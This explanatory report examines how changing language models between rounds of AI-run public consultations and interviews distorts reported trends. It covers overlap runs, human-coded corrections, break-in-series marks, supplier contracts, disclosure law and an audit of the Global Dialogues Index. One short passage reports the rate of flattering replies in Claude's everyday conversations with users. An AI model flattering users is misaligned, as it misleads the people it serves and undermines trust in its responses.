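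Spoken answers had about twice as many words and took less time, while typed answers had longer sentences and more complex language. In the text interviews, answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, so an interviewer that asks more questions may get less from each. People assigned to voice dropped out most often, and most people who could choose picked text.

These figures don't isolate the effect of speaking. The text interviewer ran on a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and the voice interviewer on a separate speech model from August 2025. The word counts also include people who chose their own mode. Wuttke and colleagues rightly present the result as a comparison of two complete systems. A town that replaced its text chatbot with a voice interviewer between rounds would change the model, the mode and probably the mix of people who finish.

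Voice adds transcription errors too. According to Tirumala and colleagues, good speech recognition gets about 5% of English words wrong, but the average is nearer 11% when transcribing live. In a 600-word interview, those rates mean about 30 and 65 wrong words. If a newer system recognises "Mill Lane" more reliably, the street will appear in more transcripts even if participants mention it no more often. According to the review, people also tend to round numbers more when they speak than when they type. Three of the review's four authors work for the company that built the telephone interviewer, but on these points they are describing weaknesses of their own kind of product.

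A town should change one thing at a time. If it wants to offer voice interviews, it should keep the old text interviewer for a random group of residents in the round that introduces them. It should also keep the audio recordings, if residents agree, so that it can at least transcribe them again when the software changes.

### Anthropic Interviewer and its returning participants

Anthropic Interviewer is the largest interviewing project of this kind, and Anthropic intends to use it for comparisons over time. Claude drafts the interview guide for researchers to revise, conducts the interviews and helps analyse them. A new version of Claude could therefore change the questions, the follow-ups and the coding.

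| Interviews | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First test, published December 2025 | 1,250 professionals | AI at work |
| One week in December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Hopes and fears about AI |
| March 2026, with a follow-up survey in September | 2,192 Claude users, 624 of whom returned | Wellbeing and AI use |

The first two exercises asked different people about different subjects, so they do not form a trend. But when Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool, the company said it could now run regular studies to track how people's relationship with AI changes. In a privacy notice covering sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic tells people who take part in more than one study that it may analyse their responses together to see how their views change over time.

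Following the same people across rounds reduces differences in who takes part, but it doesn't control for a change of interviewer. If a new model interviews every returning participant, each person's two transcripts can differ solely because the model changed.

To judge such a comparison, readers need to know which snapshot conducted each round. The December 2025 announcement and Anthropic's overview of the tool's three stages both describe the tool as "powered by Claude". The main article on the 80,508 interviews calls it "a version of Claude". None of the three specifies which version. The article refers readers to an appendix on its methods, which is worth checking before asking the company.

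Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is the first of these studies to return to the same people. News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that participants' average confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale between March and September. Among those aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points.

Because these are ratings, a new coding model cannot have caused the fall. An interview could still affect a rating that comes after it, for example by asking people which skills they have lost, so the order of the questions matters. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Diario TI's *Anthropic* notes that only 28% of participants completed the follow-up and that people who had cut down on Claude dropped out more often. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* points out that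 many young people start a course or a job in September.

A change of model is more likely to affect figures from the interviews. According to Diario TI, 25% of the youngest group said in interviews that they had lost a skill, against 7% of people over 45. Both groups answered in the same round, so comparing them does not involve two different interviewers. But if a later round with a new model found 35% in the youngest group, the extra 10 points could come from a follow-up question that the old model seldom asked.

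Claude's manner with users changed during those six months. HuffPost Greece reports that flattering replies appeared in 8% of women's conversations in spring and 1% in September, while the figure for men fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. These were participants' everyday conversations, not their interviews. If the interviewer changed in a similar way, people who once got encouragement for a gloomy answer might now get a neutral question.

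Anthropic can recruit more participants than towns can, so it can detect smaller model effects. If it gave the old interviewer to one in ten of 80,000 participants and the newest version to the rest, it could detect a model effect of about 1.7 percentage points on an answer that half of participants give. Running both models costs little for an organisation of that size and would make its comparisons over time much more credible.

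### When the old interviewer is gone

If the town has already lost access to the old model, it cannot measure how changing the model affected its interviews. It may still have some data that the interviewer did not influence.

Closed questions are the best of these if residents answered the same ones in both rounds before any contact with the model. A written form is safer than a chatbot that reads the questions out. The German study asked its survey questions about migration after the interview. That order suits a study of how people experience the two formats, but it would leave a town with no answers unaffected by the interview. From its next round on, the town should put two or three questions about the closures on the sign-up page.

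Residents' first replies may also be comparable. If the chatbot opened both rounds with the same fixed sentence, such as "What do you think of the plan to close Mill Lane to cars?", residents had seen nothing else from the model when they answered. Staff can code each transcript only up to the end of that reply. They will lose most of the detail, and safety will come up less often than in the full interviews, but the figures for the two rounds will not depend on either model's follow-up questions. This method doesn't work if the model wrote its own greeting or reworded the question.

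A third option is to give a random group of residents a form with fixed open questions instead of a model, and to repeat this in every round. No model then influences the trend in their answers. With 300 people in each round, the margin of error on a change in a 50% answer is 8 points, so the town can confirm a large shift but not a small one. The town also has to set up this group before the model changes. If it adds the group only in round two, it can compare the form's results with the new model's but not with the old model's.

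The town can also test the new interviewer on old conversations. Staff take 200 stored transcripts, cut each one just after a resident's answer, and have the new model write the next question. They mix these with the questions the old model actually asked, hide which model wrote each one, and sort them all as requests for detail, new subjects, suggestions, or several questions at once. For example, a resident wrote, "The ambulance took ages last winter." The old model asked, "What happened?" The new one writes, "Would you support the plan if emergency vehicles were exempt?"

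If 10 of the old model's 200 questions contain a suggestion and 60 of the new one's do, the council has good reason to distrust any rise in support for exemptions. If the two sets look alike, the change of model is less likely to have had a large effect, though small differences can build up over a conversation. Outside researchers could run the same test on Anthropic Interviewer, because Anthropic released the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews.

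The test covers only one question at a time, because once the new model asks something different, the stored transcript has no reply to it. A simulated reply is no substitute for the resident's own. The town can count how often the new model would have suggested an exemption, but not how many residents would have agreed.

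## Reporting a trend and judging one that others report

The claims a council may publish depend on which checks it carried out. The table gives the permitted claim for each, using the town's figures for mentions of safety. All the rows are about the letters except the last, which is about the chatbot interviews.

| What the town did | What it may say | Where it must declare a break in series |
|---|---|---|
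| Reran nothing | "Model A assigned safety to 30% of letters in 2026, and model B to 42% in 2027." It may not say that mentions rose. | Between 2026 and 2027, for every figure a model produced |
| Had the new model recode the earlier round | "With model B coding both years, the share went from 39% to 42%." | Between the 30% it first published and the new series |
| Had both models code both rounds | "The share rose by 3 or 4 points, depending on the model. Changing models added another 8 or 9." | Between model A's series and model B's |
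| Corrected both rounds with human-coded samples | "The share rose from 33% to 38%, by the standard of people applying our codebook." | Between the uncorrected figures and the corrected ones |
| Assigned residents at random to the old or new interviewer | "With the old interviewer, 44% mentioned safety in 2026 and 48% in 2027, a difference that could be due to chance. The new interviewer raised the figure by about 10 points." | Between the old interviewer's series and the new one's, which starts at 58% |

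A town that uses models for both interviewing and coding may need several of these checks, because a human-coded sample of transcripts can't show what a different interviewer would have asked.

None of the claims is about residents in general, since the participants chose to take part.

### How to mark a break

A break in series is a published notice that readers should not directly compare the results before and after a certain point. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, prints a small "b" beside a figure that follows a break. Statisticians often leave a gap in the line on a chart for the same reason. The town could publish this:

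| Letters that mention safety | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes, uncorrected | 30% | 42% (b) |
| Corrected with human codes | 33% | 38% |

*(b) Break in series. A different model coded the 2027 letters. Do not compare this figure with the one for 2026.*

The mark belongs beside the number, because journalists and councillors copy tables and charts without the notes on methods. If the council knows the size of the model effect, it should print that too, as the American health statisticians did when they published comparability ratios for causes of death.

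A break applies only to the figures that the change affected. If residents used the sign-up page to rate how important safety is, before using any model, that series can continue. The council can also repair a break later by recoding the letters it has stored. If it has run five yearly rounds but kept only the letters from the last three, it can recode those three rounds and leave the break before them.

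Declaring a break is honest, but it is a poor substitute for an overlap run, because a panel that meets every two months and declares a break each time has no two rounds it can compare.

### The town's published sentence

With a human-coded sample from each round, the council could write:

> Of the 2,000 letters we received in 2027, 38% mentioned safety, up from 33% of the 2,000 we received in 2026. The rise of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of 4 points either way. A language model coded all the letters, and we corrected its results using people's coding of 400 letters from each year. Our 2026 report gave 30%, using a different model without this correction. Residents chose whether to write, so these figures do not show how common the concern is in the town as a whole.

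The margin is 4 points rather than 4.3 because the claim covers only these letters.

A busy press officer might instead write, "Residents' concern about safety has jumped from 30% to 42%." That treats letter-writers as if they were all residents, treats a mention as a concern, and attributes the whole difference to the public.

### Choosing the comparison before seeing the results

Anyone who can choose the model after seeing the results can choose which trend to report. For the town's letters, model B shows a rise of 3 points, model A shows 4 and the corrected figures show 5. A councillor who wants safety barriers could choose the 5, and an opponent could choose the 3 and defend it just as well.

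The more models and prompts staff try, the more results they can choose from. Suppose nothing has changed between rounds, but each combination of model and prompt shows a rise or fall, typically about 3 points and independent of the others. The largest rise will average about 2.5 points among three combinations and 4.6 among ten, and somebody who prefers a fall can find one just as large. Real models share some errors, so their results would usually vary less, but the tests by Baumann and colleagues showed how easily selective choice can produce a false finding.

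Staff can skew a trend without being dishonest. If the first run shows concern about safety falling just after a cyclist's death, they will probably suspect the prompt and try another, but they may stop there if it shows the rise they expected. Setting the plan in advance makes them check either result equally hard.

The town should publish a dated plan before anyone sees the second round's codes. One page is enough:

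- The model snapshots, prompts and codebook that staff will use.
- The themes for which the council will report a trend. The town might choose safety, parking and disabled access.
- The comparison that will supply the headline figure, such as the corrected change between rounds.
- The number of letters that people will code, and how staff will draw them.
- What the council will say if the margin includes zero.
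- What it will do if a model becomes unavailable, and when it will declare a break.

Staff can still depart from the plan if, for example, the new model fails on long letters. They should then give the reason and publish the planned result beside the revised one.

Registering a plan is already practical in public engagement. In 2025 the British innovation foundation Nesta asked members of the public about the UK government's Consult tool and registered its methods on a public website for research plans. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports the results.

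### Who should approve a switch

The person who approves a new model should be accountable for the published result and have no stake in what it shows. In the town, that rules out the transport department, which proposed the closures, and the supplier, whose costs may fall if the council accepts a cheaper model. The head of research or the council's monitoring officer would be a better choice.

For a model that codes stored letters, the approver needs to see a successful overlap run and can decide at any time before publication. A new interviewer needs approval before the round opens, because residents cannot take part again if the choice turns out badly. If the council has to switch at once, for example after a security failure, it should record why and declare a break if it can't run the comparison.

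Nesta offers a partial template for such a rule. It recommends that the Incubator for AI re-evaluate performance and risks if it moves Consult to a different model. It also requires a new public assessment after significant changes, including technical changes that harm accuracy, bias, privacy, environmental impact or resistance to manipulation. But a more accurate model would pass all those tests and could still add 9 points to a theme. For repeated consultations, the list should also include comparability with earlier rounds.

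### Contract terms that keep comparison possible

An organiser usually discovers that it needs the old model after the supplier has removed it. Four contract terms can prevent most of the trouble:

| Term | What the town should ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot names | The supplier names the snapshot behind each task and changes it only with written consent. | The model may change without the council knowing. |
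| Notice | The supplier gives a minimum notice period and passes on any retirement notice from the model's maker within a week. | The council learns of the retirement too late to compare the models. |
| Overlap period | The old and new versions are both available, at the usual price, until the comparison is complete. | The council can measure the change under the new model only. |
| Export | The council can download the original answers, translations, full transcripts and uncorrected codes, with a number for each participant. | The next supplier cannot reprocess the earlier round. |

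How much notice the town needs before a supplier retires a model depends on the model's role. If the model codes letters, the town can compare it with its successor on letters it already has. The town might need two months to choose the successor and one month for the overlap run, so three months' notice would be enough. A model that conducts interviews has to stay available for the whole of another round. If a yearly round closes on 31 May and the supplier announces the model's retirement the next day, the town needs a full year's notice to use it once more.

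Few suppliers will promise this for a model snapshot that may last only 16 months. If the supplier won't, the town can run both interviewers a year early, host an interviewer with open weights, or accept a break in the trend. A supplier that resells another company's model can't guarantee more than that company has guaranteed to it, so the council should ask to see those terms.

Remesh, a company whose platform hosts online group conversations, advertises that it translates every response into the organiser's default language and lets clients download the translated results. This is convenient for analysis when participants use several languages, but before signing a contract, a client should check that the download also includes the original text.

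Privacy terms can also leave the organiser with the only copy of the consultation data. The Incubator told Nesta that its contract prevents OpenAI from storing this data or training on it. That protects respondents, but it also means a department that deletes answers can't later recover them from OpenAI.

The overlap run should not cost much, since the Incubator put OpenAI's charges for one recent consultation at less than £240.

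### The same model, the best model or no trend

People who agree on all these methods can still disagree about what an organiser owes its participants.

One view is that participants are owed the same model each time, so that a resident who wrote about safety in 2026 and one who wrote the same thing in 2027 count equally. Switching models can prevent this even if the new model is better. People seem to value consistency. One of the benefits of Consult listed in Nesta's sessions was that it applies the same process to every consultation, and at least 74% of participants in the sessions rated each listed benefit as important. However, nobody asked them whether the process had to use the same model each year.

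Others would say that participants are owed the best tool available now. If model B finds letters in clumsy English that model A misses, keeping model A to keep the rounds comparable is unfair to the residents who wrote them. The Incubator leans this way. It told Nesta that all its tools can change models when price, performance, environmental impact or other factors justify it, and that it chose OpenAI's model for Consult because that model had outperformed the others. There are also reasons to switch besides accuracy. Many of Nesta's discussion groups were uncomfortable relying on an American company's model, and Nesta recommended exploring alternatives.

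An organiser can also treat each round separately and claim no trend. Consultations exist to inform particular decisions, and differences in turnout, wording and news would make rounds hard to compare even if the model stayed the same. This approach suits Engaged California's first three exercises, which asked different people different questions. When a question is repeated, though, readers will compare the published percentages even if the organiser doesn't, so the organiser still has to state in the published results that the model changed between rounds.

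These views differ mainly on whether a decision rests on the change or on the current level. Suppose the council has agreed to build new crossings if more than a third of letters mention safety. It needs an accurate figure for 2027, and last year's model is irrelevant. The two models give 34% and 42%, both above a third, but 34% is so close to the threshold that mistakes by model A could mean the true figure is below it. The corrected figure is 38%, with a margin of about 3 points, so the council can go ahead.

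Now suppose the council installed temporary barriers after the first round and will remove them if mentions of safety rise by more than 3 points. That decision depends on the change, so both rounds need the same treatment. The corrected rise is 5 points, with a margin of 4, so the true rise could be anywhere from 1 to 9 points. Because that range includes values above and below 3, the letters that were enough to decide about the crossings aren't enough to decide about the barriers.

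*California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes the California governor's order of 21 May 2026, which tells departments to take account of the findings from the AI exercise where practicable. To do that, departments need to know what people think now. A later judgement about whether the state's measures had reduced people's worries would depend on how those worries had changed between rounds.

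For coding and summarising, the first two views are easy to reconcile, because two models can process the same letters. The conflict is more serious for interviews, because each resident meets only one interviewer. Keeping the old interviewer for 300 people to protect the trend may give them a worse conversation. That is acceptable if the old interviewer was good enough for everyone a year earlier, but not if the council is replacing it because it insulted people or cut them off.

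### What disclosure rules require

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a description of the algorithmic tools they use. Central government departments must do this for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, while local councils are only encouraged to. The form has a field for the model's version, but Consult's record gives the date of an API there. The record also describes the tool in general, so even a perfect entry would not show which snapshot processed which consultation. The town should name the snapshot in the consultation report itself.

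California has gone further for one programme. Assembly Bill 2103, which gives Engaged California a permanent legal basis, became law on 19 September 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) confirms. The programme begins under the new law on 1 January 2027. By 1 February each year, the Office of Data and Innovation must report to the legislature's budget committee on several matters, set out in the text that GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) reproduces. They include:

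- the platform it used and why it chose it
- the data used in each deliberation and where they came from
- the number of participants and how the office found and contacted them
- the recommendations that came out of the exercise
- whether recommendations from earlier years were carried out, and whether they improved the problem.

The law defines the platform as the technology, data infrastructure and tools that make a deliberation possible. This definition is broad enough to include a language model, but the law does not require a model's name or version. The office could meet the requirement by naming the same platform two years in a row, even if every model in it had changed. The law also requires the office to keep the platform up to date, which makes such changes likely.

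The last item on the list is the most likely to cause trouble. To show whether a recommendation helped with a problem, the office may want to ask Californians about it again and compare the answers. If it then told the legislature that something had changed, it would need the old answers and a record of the models to support that claim. An older clause in the same section requires the office to dispose of records containing personal information once it finishes an engagement with a state body. If that clause applies to participants' comments, the office should find out whether it may keep a copy with the personal details removed.

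The office can fix this without another law. AB 2103 already requires it to set standards and best practices for using the platform, so it could decide to name every snapshot in its annual report and plan an overlap run whenever it repeats a question.

UK public bodies also have a legal duty to consult fairly. Under the Gunning principles, named after a court case of 1985, a body must:

1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
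2. give enough information for people to respond intelligently
3. allow enough time for them to do so
4. conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

The fourth principle matters most here. It concerns responses to the current consultation, so it does not require a council to keep last year's model or report a trend. It also does not make the consultation a vote, so one letter about ambulance access may deserve more attention than 800 mentions of safety. A correct percentage does not prove that anyone considered the responses. But if councillors rely on a rise in concern that came from the software, they give weight to something respondents did not write.

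The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* asks what audit standards would convince a court that a body that used AI had considered responses thoroughly. It leaves the question open, but recommends linking each theme back to people's exact words and stating clearly where the body used AI and how it checked the output. It also expects consultation reports to include short notes on both the human and the machine work. For a repeated consultation, such a note should name the models used in each round.

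Nesta's findings suggest that people would welcome this. Its 144 participants, chosen to broadly reflect the UK population, met in 18 small groups in May and June 2025. By the end, 60% felt positive about using Consult in public services and 18% felt negative. But only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, and more than 75% still worried that somebody could manipulate the model after hearing how the Incubator planned to prevent it. When participants could choose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight and more than half picked clear records.

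Nesta did not ask about comparing rounds, so these figures don't show which of the three views the public prefers. They also cover only one tool, Consult, at the time it used GPT-4o.

Nesta asks the same five closed questions about each tool it assesses, and uses people and AI together to find themes in the discussions. If the AI changes between assessments, the answers to the five questions will be easier to compare than the themes.

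### An audit of the Global Dialogues Index

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, asks people around the world about AI every two months. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The index is a good test because the project designed the series for comparison. In its plan for the series, *Global Dialogues*, the project promised to ask a core set of questions in every round and to publish the data openly.

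Banks (2025) explains how a round works in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, an article on the website of Prolific, which recruits the participants. About 1,000 people join a half-hour online conversation on Remesh's platform. The organisers prepare the questions in seven languages, using machine translation and human adaptation. Participants answer some questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers. The platform translates these answers as people write them and uses an algorithm to rank them by how much agreement they attract.

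Three kinds of result come out of this process, and a change of software could affect each of them differently:

| Result | Example | Where software could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages from closed questions | 67% use AI for emotional support at least monthly | Translation of the question; anything participants read before answering |
| Agreement with written answers | 49 participants agreed with "It started slowly changing its tone" | The same, plus translation of the answers, the choice of who sees each one, and any predicted votes |
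| Descriptions of what people wrote | People who had never thought AI conscious tended to reject the idea outright | Translation of the answers; any model that sorted or summarised them |

The closed questions are the strongest part of the Index because no model has to interpret the answers, but software can still affect the results. If a new translation turns "trust" into a word closer to "rely on", the percentage could change in that language. If people answer a closed question after reading other participants' translated comments, the translation model could also influence their answers. Readers therefore need to know the order of the questions as well as their wording.

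A reader should also check how many people each percentage is based on. The Index reports that 36.3% have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, gives the same figure in an earlier article, based on 1,023 people, so it appears to come from one round. If those people were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about 3 points, compared with just over 1 point for a sample of 6,000.

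Another headline figure is unclear. According to the Index, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Banks also gives 58%, but as the share who trust their chatbots, compared with 30% who trust their representatives. If people could only answer "trust" or "don't trust", Banks's figures would mean that between 28% and 58% trusted chatbots but not representatives, and the share would be 58% only if nobody trusted both. The two figures may match by coincidence, for instance because one comes from a finer scale, or somebody may have reworded the result. The original survey answers would show which explanation is right.

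The Index also gives 55% as the share who trust chatbots, while Agnew's article gives 56.6%. These three figures don't establish a decline from 58% to 55%, because the margin of error on a change between two rounds of 1,000 people each is about 4.4 points, and the figures may not come from separate rounds.

The summary of the Index refers to "trends" and fast-moving shifts, but it gives nearly all its headline percentages without an earlier figure for comparison. The percentages may be accurate and important, but readers can't tell from them whether trust in chatbots is rising.

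The open answers are harder to assess. Agnew lists things an AI did that made people feel it understood them, with the number of participants who agreed with each. One answer has 49 agreements and another has 45. If 60 people saw the first and 50 saw the second, the second was more popular, with 90% agreement against 82%. Neither Agnew nor Banks reports how many people saw each answer, or whether the published counts include votes that the algorithm predicted. Agnew also compares the explanations that different groups wrote, but doesn't describe how anyone analysed the text.

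Translation probably matters less overall than these gaps, but it could still affect results for particular languages. In Pew Research Center's *The pros and cons of using professional translators vs. Google Translate*, the agreement score for coding non-English survey answers was 0.70 for professional translators and 0.67 for Pew's own coders, who worked from Google's translations. Pew warns that Google Translate may do notably worse in certain languages and contexts. Changing the translation software could therefore shift one region's figures while barely affecting the worldwide ones.

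The participants may change too. Banks explains that Prolific sets quotas by world region, and that in regions where participants are hard to reach, people from any country there can join until the places are full. Each region's share stays the same, but one round might draw mainly on Kenya and the next on Nigeria.

None of these three accounts names the models that translated or analysed the answers, or states whether those models changed during the seven rounds. The project has a separate methodology page and publishes its data, so a reader should check those first and then ask the project. Any model changes also matter outside this survey, because Agnew describes using the dialogues to test how well language models predict what real people think. If a translation model distorted some of the answers, other models' predictions would be compared with the distorted versions.

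Anyone with the data can check a trend by taking a closed question that was asked in every round, confirming that its English wording and position stayed the same, and plotting the results for people who answered in English. They can then do the same for each of the other six languages. If trust in chatbots rises in all seven, a change in one translation cannot explain the rise. If it jumps in only one language between two rounds, someone who speaks that language should compare the two versions of the question before anybody writes about a change in public opinion.
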